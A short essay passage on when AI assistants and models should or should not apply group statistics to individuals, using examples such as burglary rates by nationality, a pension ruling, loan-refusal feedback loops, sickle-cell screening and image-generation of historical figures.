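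Applying a figure to Karim is different. Suppose 2 in 1,000 men of one nationality commit a burglary in a given year, and 1 in 1,000 of another do. It would be accurate to say the first group's rate is twice as high, but a warning about each man in that group would be wrong 998 times in 1,000. An assistant that recommended a locked door for one nationality and a bottle of wine for the other would be treating the first as threats and the second as friends because of a difference of one man in a thousand.

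Larger differences between groups do not always justify acting on them either. The Los Angeles water department was right that women live longer on average, but the Supreme Court did not let it charge each woman more for her pension. Acting on a statistic can also help keep it true. If a bank's model refuses loans to shopkeepers in a poor district because shops there often fail, more of them will fail for lack of money.

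A model should sometimes use group statistics about an individual. Sickle-cell disease is much more common among people with West African ancestry, so a medical assistant that knows a patient's background should mention it when the symptoms fit. The statistic is relevant to what the patient asked, a blood test can quickly show whether he has the disease, and he benefits if the suggestion is right. Karim gains nothing from Anna's warning, and no test could clear him.

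History largely determines what a picture of a German soldier in 1943 should show, and Gemini got it wrong. But many requests are not for facts. Someone who wants a picture of "a doctor" has not asked how many doctors are women, and no single picture could answer that question. A rule that models must be truthful does not settle whom to draw in such cases, so the developer has to choose or let the user choose.
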